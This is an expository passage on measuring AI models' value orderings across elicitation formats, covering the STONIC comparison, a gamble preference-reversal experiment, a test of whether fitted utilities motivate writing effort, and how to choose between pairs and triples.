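In *STONIC*, the largest comparison of formats, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested 35 configurations of open-weight models on 5,144 situations, such as everyday dilemmas and conflicts over how to deploy AI. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own response. Software labelled the responses with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which gave each model three value orderings. Seventeen configurations had complete enough data for the comparison.

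| Formats compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | 0.43 |

The highest-ranked values also differed: conformity and benevolence in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free text. Scores on a standard 40-item values questionnaire had almost no correlation with the free text (0.04).

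In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it compared the five responses in pairs, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. The model's own answer focused on legal options and safety. In the median configuration, models chose the response they had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half.

These correlations are hard to judge without knowing how high they could have been. Chetvergov and colleagues drew only one answer per prompt, at temperature zero, so they have no measure of how consistent each format's results are when repeated. Ratings and choices concerned the same written responses with the same labels, so labelling errors affected both orderings alike and may have raised the 0.73 correlation between them. The free text needed new labels, and errors in those would tend to lower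 the other two correlations. Different labelling programs often disagreed about individual answers, with correlations as low as 0.31. The researchers say the data don't support one shared value profile across formats, because no configuration produced enough usable labels in all four collections of situations.

The order of the two responses significantly changed the choices of all 18 configurations with enough data to test.

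#### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet set a higher selling price on the second. A 2026 experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for the same reversal. It used 28 pairs of gambles and a separate conversation for each choice and each price.

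Separate answers can conflict by chance, so the experiment estimated how much of the conflict was unavoidable. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time. If we pair its choices and pricings at random, 59% of the pairs conflict. However we pair them, at least 45% must conflict, because 80% and 35% are 45 points apart. If a model chose and priced at random, 50% of random pairs would conflict, but its answers could be paired so that none did.

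| Reasoning setting | Conflicting answers | Unavoidable part |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 48.4% | 34.2% |
| Highest | 30.7% | 27.1% |

More reasoning removed about three-quarters of the avoidable conflict but only about a fifth of the unavoidable conflict. With ten answers to each question, noise inflates the unavoidable part somewhat, but most of the conflicts ran in the direction Lichtenstein and Slovic had found, which random answers wouldn't produce. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was better in every respect, so the conflicts arose mainly when they had to weigh probability against prize.

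Setting a price is a different task from choosing, whereas in both pairs and best-only triples the model picks a favourite. The gap between pairs and triples may therefore be smaller than the gap between pricing and choosing. Still, the result shows that a mismatch between formats can persist even when answers are more careful.

#### Coherent choices without matching effort

A value ordering can also be highly consistent and still fail to predict behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting particular policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944.

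They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges compared the texts without knowing which outcome was on offer.

| Contrast | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
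| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the high-ranked outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with at most a small effect. Wider gaps in utility made no difference, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. The other contrasts show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference. A direct appeal for effort also raised the quality of the same kinds of text, so the models had room to improve.

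Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't act as incentives, but they tested only writing quality, so their result doesn't show that the preferences affect nothing. No one has run the same test with utilities from triples, and agreement between the orderings from pairs and triples wouldn't show that either one motivates a model.

### Choosing a format

The best format depends on how the ordering will be used. If a deployed model will choose between two actions at a time, pairs measure the relevant choices directly. If it will choose among more, as an agent picking its next step usually does, sets of about the same size, made up of options it will meet in use, are a better test. An ordering from pairs predicts those choices only if adding a third option makes little difference, which is the assumption under test.

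Pairs suit a general-purpose ordering of a short list because each judgement is simple, there are only two presentation orders to balance, and a complete set of pairs reveals cycles. Pokharel and colleagues add that pairs keep prompts short, while ranking a large group at once is prone to error. Jee and Shaw argue that a forced choice between two options makes a model state a preference despite its training to stay neutral, and they cite evidence that combining pairwise choices gives more reliable rankings than asking for ranked labels directly. But forcing a choice may also record preferences the model doesn't have.

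The strongest argument for triples is that they provide information that no number of pairs can. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues studied a Thurstone model in which the appeal of different options can rise and fall together. They proved that for any such model with three or more options, infinitely many others predict the same pairwise choices. Best-of-three choices identify the model, apart from changes of scale that affect no choice.

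In the earlier example of near-duplicates, where all three pairs split evenly, loyalty would win 43% of the triples under this model if the spreads were equal and the appeals of honesty and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.8. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give a method that doesn't need every possible triple from a long list, because the number it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Their proof assumes that the distribution of appeal is the same for every choice set, so it doesn't cover context effects.

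When every presentation order is used, a set of triples that covers each pair once takes as many prompts as comparing all the pairs, however long the list. *RLPO* (2026), a study of ranking product reviews, notes that the number of pairs grows quickly with the length of the list and that methods using small groups aim to save effort. Under this design, triples save effort only if each answer provides more information than an answer about a pair.

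Larger sets give still more comparisons per answer. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) used sets of four, where naming the best and worst settles five of the six pairs. This suits scoring a long list of texts, but four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and each pair appears with two other options that could influence the comparison. Triples are easier to interpret for nine values, where the aim is to find out whether other options affect how a pair is ranked.

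A researcher who can't run a full matched experiment can start with all 36 pairs and add triples only for the pairs with narrow margins, since a third option is most likely to change their order.
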